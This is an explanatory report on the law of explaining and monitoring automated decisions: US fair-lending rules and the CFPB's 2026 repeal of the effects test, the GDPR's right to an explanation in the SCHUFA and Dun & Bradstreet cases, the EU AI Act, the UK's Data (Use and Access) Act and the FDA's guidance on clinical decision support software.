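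To estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid, lenders can check credit files to see whether those applicants borrowed elsewhere and repaid, although another lender may have charged a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Lenders can also approve, at random, some applicants the model would refuse, which gives the cleanest evidence but is expensive. If a bank lends $8,000 each to 25 such people and five default, the true default rate among refused applicants could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 41%. To estimate the rate to within five percentage points either way, the bank would need around 250 loans. If a fifth of those borrowers default and the bank loses half of each defaulted loan, it would lose $200,000.

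A bank knows its approval rates on the day it decides, which made disparate impact the more practical of the two tests for anyone outside the bank. But a gap in approval rates between groups does not by itself show that the model was wrong about anyone.

### Upstart's figures

Upstart, an online lender that considers education and job history alongside credit files, reported its results to a regulator. In 2017 the CFPB issued its first no-action letter to the company. According to the CFPB's *Supporting consumer-friendly innovation announcing our first no-action letter*, the letter meant that the Bureau's staff had no present intention of recommending action against Upstart under ECOA. The CFPB announced that, in exchange, Upstart would share information about its loan applications, how it decided which to approve and whether its model widened access to credit.

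Upstart compared its model with a traditional one on its own applicants. The CFPB's *Update credit access and no-action letter* reported that Upstart's model approved 27% more people, and that the average annual interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower. Both figures are relative, so if the traditional model approved 100 people at an average of 20%, Upstart's would approve 127 at about 16.8%. Banking Dive adds that Upstart's model approved people with middling credit scores (FICO scores of 620 to 660) about twice as often.

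These impressive numbers come from Upstart's own simulations, which the Bureau did not replicate. They combine the effects of the extra data and the machine learning, so they can't show which of the two helped. Most importantly, they measure access to credit and don't show whether borrowers repaid. Approving 27% more people is good for those people only if most of them can repay. The Bureau did describe a check on whether people from different groups with similar predicted risk defaulted at the same rate. That is a good test, though it can only cover people who got a loan.

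The arrangement ended in 2022 at Upstart's request. The company wanted to change its model without waiting for the Bureau to review the changes.

In December 2020 Upstart also agreed with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, that the civil-rights law firm Relman Colfax would examine its model as an outside monitor. The firm found a gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants that was large enough to justify a search for alternatives. When the monitorship ended in 2024, the firm and Upstart still disagreed about whether a less discriminatory model was accurate enough to count as a real alternative, which left open how much accuracy a lender should give up to reduce a disparity.

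### The repeal of April 2026

On 22 April 2026, almost a year after withdrawing its circulars on adverse-action notices, the CFPB published a final rule that deleted the effects test from Regulation B. The rule took effect on 21 July. Lenders may now use a neutral criterion whatever its effect on protected groups, unless someone designed or applied it as a proxy to intentionally help or harm those groups. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) calls the rule the most significant change to the regulation since it began.

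The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) sets out the legal case against disparate-impact liability in lending. An executive order of April 2025 had told agencies to eliminate such liability as far as possible, but the Bureau bases its argument on the wording of ECOA. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under laws that refer to the effects of an act. The main employment discrimination law covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. ECOA only forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and so on. When the Federal Reserve Board adopted the effects test in 1977, it relied entirely on committee reports, including one in which senators wrote that courts were free to look at effects.

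The Bureau received about 64,500 comments, and most of them opposed the change. The objection it found hardest to answer concerned another section of the Fair Housing Act, section 805, which covers home loans. Its wording is much like ECOA's and also lacks a phrase about effects, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims.

The Bureau replied that section 805 has textual clues that ECOA lacks, in particular an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination. The distinction is fair, but the Bureau conceded in a footnote that Congress added the exemption well after it enacted section 805.

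Opponents also pointed out that ECOA makes punitive damages depend partly on how far a violation was "intentional", which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The Bureau thinks the word may only distinguish degrees of intent, such as deliberate and reckless conduct. The two sides also disagree about how to interpret the lack of court rulings on the question. No appeals court has rejected disparate impact under ECOA, but the Bureau could find only two that had accepted it, one of them in a decision later vacated on other grounds. Neither court had analysed the statute's text.

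Many commenters also argued that disparate impact mattered most for automated models, where intent is hardest to prove. The Bureau answered that lenders remain liable if they deliberately use a neutral factor as a proxy for race. That would cover an engineer who chose postcodes to keep out Black applicants, but not the more likely case, in which the model gives weight to postcodes because they predicted default in the old data and nobody at the bank intended to discriminate.

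The Bureau worried that disparate impact pushes lenders to take race into account. The worry has some basis, since engineers searching for a less discriminatory model need information about groups to measure the gap between them. Opponents replied that the Bureau gave no example of a lender adjusting its policies this way. The Bureau also thought the old test burdened AI developers and discouraged new products. America's Credit Unions makes the same case for its members in *Final Regulation B rule will provide clarity and protect consumers*, arguing that the change will reduce uncertainty and avoid discouraging inclusive credit programmes.

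There is little evidence on how large these effects are. GAO, the audit office of Congress, notes that the CFPB expected compliance costs to fall but had no data to estimate by how much.

Several commenters asked the Bureau to confirm that lenders could keep estimating applicants' race to test their own results. It declined, partly because the answer would be too detailed for a regulation. The rule doesn't forbid a bank from computing the ratio of 0.70, but the bank can't be sure whether acting on that number would count as discrimination.

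### The lawsuits and the law that remains

On 27 May 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued the CFPB in Washington. In its statement on the case, *NFHA sues CFPB ECOA rule change*, the alliance warns of greater risk from lenders' algorithms. Two of the other plaintiffs are companies. BLDS provides statistical analysis to clients including financial institutions, and SolasAI develops software, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). Such companies have a commercial interest in lenders testing for disparities. The plaintiffs' lawyers include Relman Colfax, Upstart's former monitor.

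The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case is pending, and the last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) predicts an appeal and suggests that the Supreme Court might well side with the CFPB because ECOA lacks the usual wording.

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another suit in Boston on 29 October. The NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund represent the plaintiffs, and the NCLC announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

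Until a court rules, the effect depends on the type of loan and the state. Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, as the NCLC explains, although the housing department has proposed repealing its own regulation on them. The woman who wanted $8,000 has no such claim because her loan is unrelated to a home. She would need a state law like New York's or a judge willing to reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA. The CFPB did not change her right to an adverse-action notice.

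### Colorado's two laws

Colorado made a similar change at almost the same time. Its 2024 law, SB 24-205, would have covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions on loans, jobs, housing and other important matters. Companies using these systems would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which the law defined to include unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment. They would also have had to complete yearly impact assessments covering how a system's performance was measured and how it would be monitored after release.

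The law never took effect. The legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026, and on 14 May the governor signed SB 26-189, which replaced it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises the new law. Its main duties start on 1 January 2027 and require companies to keep records and tell people about the technology, but it drops the duty of care and the impact assessments.

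The notice after an adverse decision survived with different wording. The version of SB 26-189 that the Senate passed in May, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), can be set against the 2024 text, though the House made some amendments afterwards:

| | 2024 law | 2026 bill, Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | The "principal reason or reasons" for it | A plain-language description of it |
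| The system's part | How far, and in what way, it contributed | The role it played |
| Personal data | Types and sources, in the notice | Types, categories and sources, on request |

A description of the system's role can be much less informative than a reason. "An automated score contributed to our decision to refuse your application" would describe the role accurately but give the applicant nothing to dispute. She can also see and correct her data, and request a review by a person with the authority to overturn the decision. Under the Senate version, that reviewer must have access to the "principal factors" behind the system's output. The 2024 law would have given similar information to the applicant.

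The weaker wording matters less to borrowers than to people turned down by an employer or a landlord, because ECOA still entitles borrowers to principal reasons. In the Senate version, a lender can use its federal notice to satisfy Colorado's requirement if the notice covers everything the state asks for. Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules on the content of the notice by 1 January 2027, and could use them to require more detail.

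## The disputed right to an explanation in European data protection law

American credit law explicitly gives refused borrowers a right to reasons. The GDPR is much less clear, but it covers far more decisions. Since May 2018 it has applied to almost any organisation that handles personal data in the EU, so its rules on automated decisions bind employers, insurers and phone companies as well as lenders. Scholars argued for years about whether those rules include a right to an explanation, and the Court of Justice settled the main point only in 2025.

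### What the regulation provides

| Provision | When it applies | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | When a company collects her data or obtains it from someone else | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and their significance and "envisaged consequences" |
| Article 15 | Whenever she asks | The same information, along with a copy of her data |
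| Article 22 | When a solely automated decision seriously affects her | Human intervention, and a chance to state her view and contest the decision |
| Recital 71 | In the same situation as Article 22 | All of this, plus "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" |

Article 22 covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Refusing a loan qualifies, but choosing which advertisement to show usually does not. People have a right not to be subject to such a decision unless it is necessary for a contract with them, authorised by law, or based on their explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must offer the safeguards in the table.

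In the GDPR, the word "explanation" occurs only in Recital 71, one of the 173 numbered paragraphs at the start of the law that set out its purposes. The Court of Justice has held since the 1980s that a recital can help judges interpret a rule but cannot itself be a rule.

Under Recital 71, companies should also use sound statistical procedures, correct sources of error and prevent discriminatory effects. This comes close to a duty to check results, but like the explanation in the same recital, it is not binding. Article 35, which is binding, requires companies to carry out an impact assessment before starting high-risk processing and to review it if the risk changes. No article requires a company to measure how often its automated decisions are wrong.

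### How the explanation ended up in a recital

The idea of a right to an explanation is older than the GDPR. A 1978 French law let people learn and contest the reasoning behind automated processing when someone used the results against them. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people a right to know "the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

The Commission's January 2012 proposal to replace the directive listed human intervention as a safeguard but did not mention an explanation. The European Parliament's March 2014 version of the article on profiling required companies to offer a human assessment and an explanation of the decision reached after it. The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council, agreed in June 2015 on a version that mentioned the explanation only in a recital. The final text, which the two sides settled that December, followed the Council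 on this point.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi treat this history as evidence that the legislators deliberately chose not to create a binding right. It does show that an attempt to put an explanation requirement in an article failed, but it is weaker evidence of why, because the final negotiations took place in private. A negotiator could have given up the Parliament's wording believing that Article 15 already covered the point.

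The Parliament's draft would also have given people less than it seems. A person would have carried out the "assessment" in it, so the company would have had to explain the decision it reached after that human review, and perhaps not the computer's original decision. Recital 71 kept the phrase "such assessment" but refers only to human "intervention" earlier in the text, so it is unclear which decision the explanation covers.

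### Four readings of the same words

Goodman and Flaxman started the argument in 2016 with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, a short paper for machine-learning researchers. They reasoned that people can have meaningful information about a model's logic only if someone can explain in words how it gets from inputs to predictions. At a minimum, a bank should be able to tell an applicant which inputs matter most and whether belonging to a minority makes a refusal more likely. They concluded that the regulation would in effect create a right to explanation, but said little about which provision would create it.

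Wachter and colleagues replied that there was no such right. Their argument has three premises:

1. Only the articles bind, and Article 22 lists its safeguards without mentioning an explanation.
2. Articles 13 and 14 apply when a company obtains the data. It has made no decision yet, so it can only describe how its system works in general.
3. Article 15 repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, including the forward-looking "envisaged consequences", so it requires the same general description even after a decision.

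If all three hold, the refused applicant can find out what kinds of data the bank's model uses and what a low score leads to, but not why she scored 0.64.

The argument depends on what Article 15 requires. Few people dispute that recitals aren't binding, or that a company cannot explain a decision before making it. But people can use Article 15 after a decision, and the same wording may require different information once there is a result to explain. Some case law supported Wachter and colleagues. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice, applying the older rules, allowed the credit agency SCHUFA to keep its scoring formula secret, including the weight of each factor.

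In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, Selbst and Powles (2017) argued that information provided under Article 15 must be meaningful to the person it concerns, who needs it to use her other rights. Article 22 lets her contest a decision, which she can hardly do without knowing what it was based on. They therefore thought Article 15 required whatever information would make a challenge possible, a conclusion that didn't depend on Recital 71.

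They also doubted that general and specific explanations are as separate as Wachter and colleagues assumed. If a model always gives the same answer to the same inputs, an applicant's result can be worked out from her data and a complete description of the model. This is correct in principle, but such a description would amount to the formula itself, which most applicants could not use.

*Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), by Edwards and Veale, argued that the dispute was about the wrong remedy. They agreed that the legal basis was shaky, but their main objection was practical. Most people have neither the time nor the expertise to use an explanation, much as they don't read the privacy notices they accept. Many harms also fall on groups, and an explanation given to one person won't reveal them. Edwards and Veale put more hope in impact assessments, certification of systems, and organisations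 that can complain on people's behalf.

This objection would apply even if the right existed beyond doubt, so it doesn't contradict Selbst and Powles. People who have help can also do more with an explanation than the objection implies. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to explain several automated decisions to drivers, including some dismissals that Uber had described as involving staff. A union backed the drivers, few of whom would have got that far alone.

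### When a score counts as a decision

Companies could once avoid these duties by splitting a decision between them. A credit agency would calculate a score, and a bank would use it to refuse a loan. The agency could then argue that it hadn't made the decision, while the bank didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

SCHUFA made this argument after a bank refused a loan to someone with a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. The agency supplied the score and a general outline of its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. Hesse's state data protection authority declined to act, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the EU Court of Justice.

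On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled against SCHUFA, a German credit agency, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The Court reasoned that an applicant could otherwise get the information from neither the agency nor the bank. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition that companies must respect even if nobody complains.

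How strongly a lender has to draw on the score remains uncertain. A bank that refuses everyone below a fixed score clearly draws on it strongly enough. This is much less clear when a loan officer weighs the score against a payslip and a conversation, and the applicant usually has no way of knowing what the officer did.

### The €10 phone contract

The SCHUFA ruling decided who has to explain an automated credit assessment but left open what the explanation must contain. That question arose in an Austrian case, in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

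The customer, called CK in the court papers, complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the logic behind the assessment. The company appealed. In 2019 a federal court found that the company had given CK neither meaningful information nor adequate reasons for withholding it. CK then asked the city of Vienna, the responsible authority, to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying the company had already done enough, and CK took the matter to Vienna's administrative court.

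The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what CK would need. The expert's list included the personal data behind the score, the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and other people's scores from the months before and after. CK could have used the other scores to check whether the company had applied the same rule to everyone. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

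On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the CJEU held that Dun & Bradstreet had to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that let CK understand which personal data the company had used and how. The court called this "a genuine right to an explanation".

The Court's reasoning was similar to that of Selbst and Powles. It held that Article 15 is meant to let people use their other rights, and that nobody can effectively contest an automated decision without understanding it. The Court also compared language versions of the regulation, such as the French, which refers to "useful" information where the English has "meaningful". It concluded that the information must be both relevant and intelligible. Recital 71 supported this reading but was not its only basis.

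The Court rejected a list of every step in the calculation as well as the bare algorithm. Even a very small formula shows why neither helps much. Suppose a credit agency calculates a score *s* from the number of years someone has lived at her address, *y*, and the number of unpaid bills on her file, *d*:

*s* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where *z* = 0.6 + 0.3*y* − 1.2*d*

The phone company accepts anyone who scores at least 0.70. A customer with one year at her address and one unpaid bill has *z* = −0.3 and a score of 0.43. She might not be able to tell from the formula why she was refused. The Court suggested that a company might instead give her what amounts to a counterfactual explanation. In this case, it could tell her that without the unpaid bill, *z* would be 0.9 and her score 0.71, which is enough to pass, and that she would also have passed if she had lived at the same address for nearly five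 years.

If the debt were a stranger's, only the statement about the bill would help her. The Court did not make such explanations compulsory or specify which change a company should mention. Its main rule is more helpful here because it requires the company to tell her which data it used. The company therefore cannot leave out the unpaid bill, and she can see that the bill isn't hers. An American adverse-action notice could omit the bill if four other factors had counted against her more.

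Companies that rely on post-hoc explanations may find the word "actually" hard to satisfy, since they would need some evidence that their explanations match what the model did. The Court did not discuss how to test this.

### Who gets to see the trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a fuller answer would reveal trade secrets, and Austrian law generally excluded access to personal data where access would endanger such secrets. The Court ruled that a country cannot have a blanket exclusion. A company that wants to withhold information must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if the information includes other people's data, such as the scores on the expert's list.

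This is a reasonable compromise. A competitor cannot get the formula by sending in a customer, and the company no longer decides alone what counts as secret. The 2014 German ruling partly survives, because an applicant may still never see the weights. But a judge or an official can now see them, and might notice if the company's explanation doesn't match its model.

The procedure works only if the authority has staff who can read a scoring model and have time to do it. It can also be so slow that few people would pursue a small dispute to the end. CK's case concerned a €10 phone contract, and more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the judgment in Luxembourg, which sent the case back to Vienna for a decision.

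### What courts and authorities have done since

German authorities and courts have applied the two judgments most visibly. In autumn 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority took the unusual step of fining a financial company €492,000 for inadequate explanations. The company's software had refused credit card applications from people with good credit, and the company did not adequately explain the refusals when the applicants asked for reasons.

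In November 2025 the Wiesbaden court returned to the original SCHUFA case and found that the agency had not explained the applicant's score well enough. A regional court in Bayreuth ordered SCHUFA to pay one claimant €3,000 in damages in April 2025, but other German courts have dismissed similar claims because the claimants could not show that any lender had relied heavily on the score.

SCHUFA has also announced a simpler score that uses twelve published criteria, so that people can calculate their own results. If other agencies followed, the rulings would have changed the scoring models as well as the letters explaining them. That would matter more to applicants than better-worded letters, though a simpler model may predict repayment less well.

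None of these decisions required a company to measure its results. The Hamburg authority found that the card company's software had refused some creditworthy applicants, but it did not order the company to count how many.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025, nine months after the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The proposal would replace the right in Article 22 not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them.

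The proposal also addressed the exception for contracts. On a strict reading, a bank cannot rely on this exception if a clerk could assess the loan, because the bank does not need software to do it. The Commission's text would have let the bank automate the decision even if a person could make it.

The change would have loosened the limits on automation but kept the duty to explain. Article 15 would still have applied to the bank's decisions, and if banks had automated more of them, more applicants would have been entitled to an explanation. The benefit to lenders would have been fewer disputes about whether they may use the software at all.

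Two other amendments were more closely related to the explanation duty. The Commission wanted to relax Article 13 so that companies would not have to tell people things they probably already know, but the exemption would not cover automated decisions, according to Mondaq's *Digital package on simplification GDPR and ePrivacy*. It also wanted to let companies refuse access requests made for purposes other than protecting the person's data, which could have hurt anyone who asks for an explanation in order to sue a lender. In February 2026 the governments proposed a narrower test in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). A company would have to demonstrate that the person had an abusive intention, for example because they offered to withdraw the request in return for some benefit.

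The February draft also appeared to drop the new structure of Article 22. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed this change in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April the country chairing the talks confirmed that its next draft kept "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions", according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026).

The governments did, however, keep the Commission's looser view of contracts in Recital 38 of the draft. A company would not have to show that only software could have made the decision, though it should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, the May version added a reminder that people have the right not to be subject to automated processing. The sentence on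 contracts remained in the June draft mandate, which is part of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). If Recital 38 is adopted, judges will be able to use it, like Recital 71, to interpret Article 22, but it won't override the article.

The governments' ambassadors agreed their negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026, two weeks after a first attempt failed. According to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026), the last round of changes strengthened trade secret protection, as Germany had insisted, and asked the Commission to report on the burden for small companies. Neither change concerns automated decisions, so the mandate probably treats Article 22 much as the June draft did.

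The June draft would strengthen the protection of trade secrets under the Data Act, a separate law on access to data from connected products such as cars and machines. Companies could refuse to disclose trade secrets under that law if the secrets were likely to end up in countries with weak legal protection. This disputed change would not reverse the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, because it would not give a credit agency a new reason to refuse an explanation under the GDPR.

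Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The German objections Rudl describes concern cookies and the proposal's lack of an impact assessment.

The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position, and negotiations cannot start until it does. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a joint draft by two of its committees, published in June, largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions. But according to Rijo, members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and the privacy group noyb counted 248 from the centre-right EPP, the largest group, that it thought would weaken privacy. The business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reports in *Digital Omnibus* that the talks have paused because of disagreements within the EPP. Rudl expects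 the Parliament to agree its position in February 2027.

The Council's drafts do not include outcome monitoring in exchange for easier automation. Their closest provision is a common EU list of the kinds of processing that require an impact assessment, with a shared template. This could make the assessments more consistent, but a company can fill in the template before its system has made any decisions.

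### A second right under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 includes a right to an explanation in a binding article, Article 86. A person has this right when a decision made using the output of certain high-risk AI systems has legal or similarly significant effects on her that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. These systems include ones for credit scoring, hiring, school admissions and welfare benefits.

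| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated ones, including a score on which someone else draws strongly | Decisions based on the output of a listed high-risk system, even if a person makes them |
| Who must explain | The company that made the decision or score | The organisation that used the system |
| What it must explain | How it actually used the person's data to reach the result | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

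Article 86 of the AI Act is most useful when a human was involved in the decision. If a loan officer weighs a credit score against a payslip, the decision may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the applicant could still ask the bank what part the score played. Article 86 would be less useful if the GDPR already entitled her to an explanation, because it applies only where other EU law does not provide the same right.

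The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The rules will now apply from December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from August 2028 to AI that forms part of regulated products such as machinery. The right to an explanation in Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it depends on their definition of a high-risk system, so it is hard to see how anyone could rely on it before December 2027.

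The AI Act is the only law in this section that clearly combines an explanation duty with outcome monitoring. Companies that supply high-risk systems must collect data on how these perform in use, and organisations that use them must watch for risks and report serious incidents. Neither duty replaces the other, so a bank that monitors its model thoroughly will still have to explain a refusal to the applicant. Because of the delay, most of both duties do not yet apply.

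### Britain's replacement for Article 22

Britain kept its own copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has gone further than the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Companies may now automate most significant decisions without relying on one of the three old exceptions. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records or ethnicity.

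In return, a company must tell people about the significant automated decisions it makes about them, and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so the rules still apply if a clerk approves every refusal without reading it.

The Act's effect on explanations is hard to judge. The British version of Article 15 still entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved, and the Act puts a new duty to provide information about decisions in an article, which the EU's legislators declined to do. But it does not specify how much a company has to disclose, so a company might try telling an applicant only that software refused her. British courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet judgment into account, but it does not bind them because it came after Brexit.

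Parliament did not add a general duty to monitor automated decisions for mistakes or unequal effects. A British lender can therefore automate more freely than before without having to check how many good borrowers its software rejects. An applicant who suspects she was wrongly rejected can ask for a person to review her case, but she may have to do so without knowing what went wrong.

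## Clinical software whose advice a doctor can check

Lenders and credit agencies have to explain their decisions, whereas US medical law gives software developers an incentive to make their products' advice checkable. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in December 2016, a product that lets a doctor check the basis of its advice can avoid regulation as a medical device. Developers may still sell software whose advice doctors can't check, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a device.

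### The four criteria

The exemption is for clinical decision support software, which gives health professionals recommendations about a patient. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, list the Act's four criteria. A product must meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a device such as a heart monitor.
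2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software to diagnose or treat a patient.

The first two criteria are about data. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the agency's current guidance, treats a single laboratory blood glucose result as medical information but readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern, so software that analyses those readings is a device. The third criterion limits the exemption to software for professionals, so an app that gives the same advice directly to patients is a device even if it explains everything.

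Developers judge whether their own products qualify, and the FDA can disagree later. After a comment period, the health secretary can also remove the exemption for a particular function that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm.

The fourth criterion does not strictly require developers to explain their software. A doctor can't use it to demand an explanation, and a developer that wants to keep its model secret can instead accept device regulation, which often means giving the FDA evidence of safety and performance before sale. The criterion's effect depends on how strictly the FDA interprets it and how much developers want to avoid device review.

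### From the 2019 draft to the 2026 revision

The FDA issued draft guidance in 2017 and revised it in September 2019. In the 2019 draft, it asked developers to describe, in plain language, the logic behind a recommendation and the data behind the algorithm. It also proposed not to enforce the device rules against opaque software that failed the fourth criterion, if the software only informed doctors' treatment of conditions that weren't serious.

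The final guidance of September 2022 dropped this leniency and set out a longer list of disclosures. Under its narrow reading of the third criterion, software that gave a risk score for a specific disease, or supported an urgent decision, was a device however well the developer explained it. McCarty (2026), in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance*, writes that the 2022 version "set a dismal record for pushback". Senator Bill Cassidy complained in 2024 that the guidance departed unacceptably from the Cures Act, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*.

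On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced it. To meet the fourth criterion under the new version, a developer should tell the doctor:

- what the product is for, and which professionals and patients it is meant for
- which inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be
- how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the general approach, the data and the results of clinical studies
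- what is relevant about this patient, including any missing or unexpected values

These are recommendations, and a developer may use another method that lets doctors review the basis for the software's advice. Only the last item on the list is about the individual patient. The list also includes study results, so the FDA, like the British privacy regulator, treats evidence of performance as part of an explanation.

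For the third item, the FDA asked in 2022 for a summary of the logic or methods behind the recommendations. It now asks for a summary of the "general approach", at a level of detail that suits the user, and says this summary "could include" the logic or methods. The change is small but may matter, because a developer could write that its product uses machine learning and add little about how.

The FDA also relaxed its policy on software that gives a single recommendation. It still considers such software to direct a doctor's judgment instead of supporting it, which fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Another predicts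 future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The second example fits the policy loosely, because a prediction is not a choice between options. These products legally remain devices, so the FDA could resume enforcement without a change in the statute.

A doctor who sees a ranked list of five drugs can at least compare them. If she sees only one, she depends more on the explanation to notice a wrong recommendation, so the new policy makes the fourth criterion more important.

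The FDA now considers urgency under the fourth criterion instead of the third, reasoning that a doctor in a hurry has no time to review the basis of a recommendation. This makes more sense, since urgent advice is still advice, but the result is the same for most products. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is still a device, and so is a version of the cardiovascular score that predicts events in the next 24 hours. The agency is concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, and expects it to be worse under time pressure.

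The FDA released no draft of the 2026 version for comment, as Medmarc points out, though anyone can comment on a guidance document after publication. According to the document's history, the agency made the January revisions under a procedure it uses for existing practices and minor changes. One passage still put urgent decisions under the third criterion, which may have been an oversight, according to an article in the National Law Review. On 29 January the FDA reissued the guidance to correct a leftover reference of this kind. Readers of a draft would probably have caught the error, and they could have objected to the policy on single recommendations before it took effect.

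### A drug checker and a risk score

Suppose a doctor prescribes propranolol for a patient with asthma, and the software warns her that patients with asthma should not take it. It shows the asthma diagnosis from the patient's record, quotes the relevant passage of the FDA-approved drug label and links to the current version. The doctor can ask the patient about the asthma, read the passage and decide for herself. This product meets all four criteria, and the FDA lists a similar one among its examples. But if nobody recorded the asthma, no warning appears, and no explanation would reveal that failure.

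Suppose a machine-learned model uses 60 items in a patient's medical record to estimate that her risk of a heart attack in the next five years is 18%. The developer lists all 60 inputs, describes the training data and reports the validation results. But nobody can follow how the model weighted the inputs to get 18%.

Doctors can check some risk scores by hand. They estimate the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, with a points table called CHA₂DS₂-VASc. A 76-year-old woman with high blood pressure gets two points for her age, one for her sex and one for her blood pressure, and her doctor can check the total of four by mental arithmetic. With the 60-input model, the doctor can check that the blood pressure in the record is right, but not whether 8% is the right answer.

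If the 60 items are ordinary test results and diagnoses, the model meets the first two criteria, and it may benefit from the new policy on the third. Whether it escapes device regulation then depends on the fourth. The closest example in the guidance is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, which its developer trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The FDA treats it as a device for three reasons:

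- The developer does not adequately disclose the inputs.
- Doctors can't see whether the validation data were independent of the training data, or how the cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity.
- Doctors get no information about the key variables that influenced a recommendation.

The developer of the heart model can address the first two points with better documentation. For the third, it could use feature attribution, as lenders do, to show the five inputs that raised the patient's score most. The FDA does not say whether this list would be enough, or how closely it would have to match what the model did. So the score would probably fail with general documentation alone, but might pass with a list of factors for each patient, even though the doctor still couldn't follow how the model weighted the inputs.

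Another pair of examples in the guidance shows that whether software counts as a device can depend on what its developer discloses. Both products rank treatments by analysing a database of clinical studies, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer product is exempt, but the depression product is a device because it does not provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

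### A clarification or a loophole

Law firms have described the 2026 revision quite differently. *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software* (Danzis and Dworkin, 2026) describes the changes as "more measured than some had anticipated", and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls them incremental. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets companies sell more products without FDA review. Both descriptions can be right, since a small change in wording can exempt many products from review.

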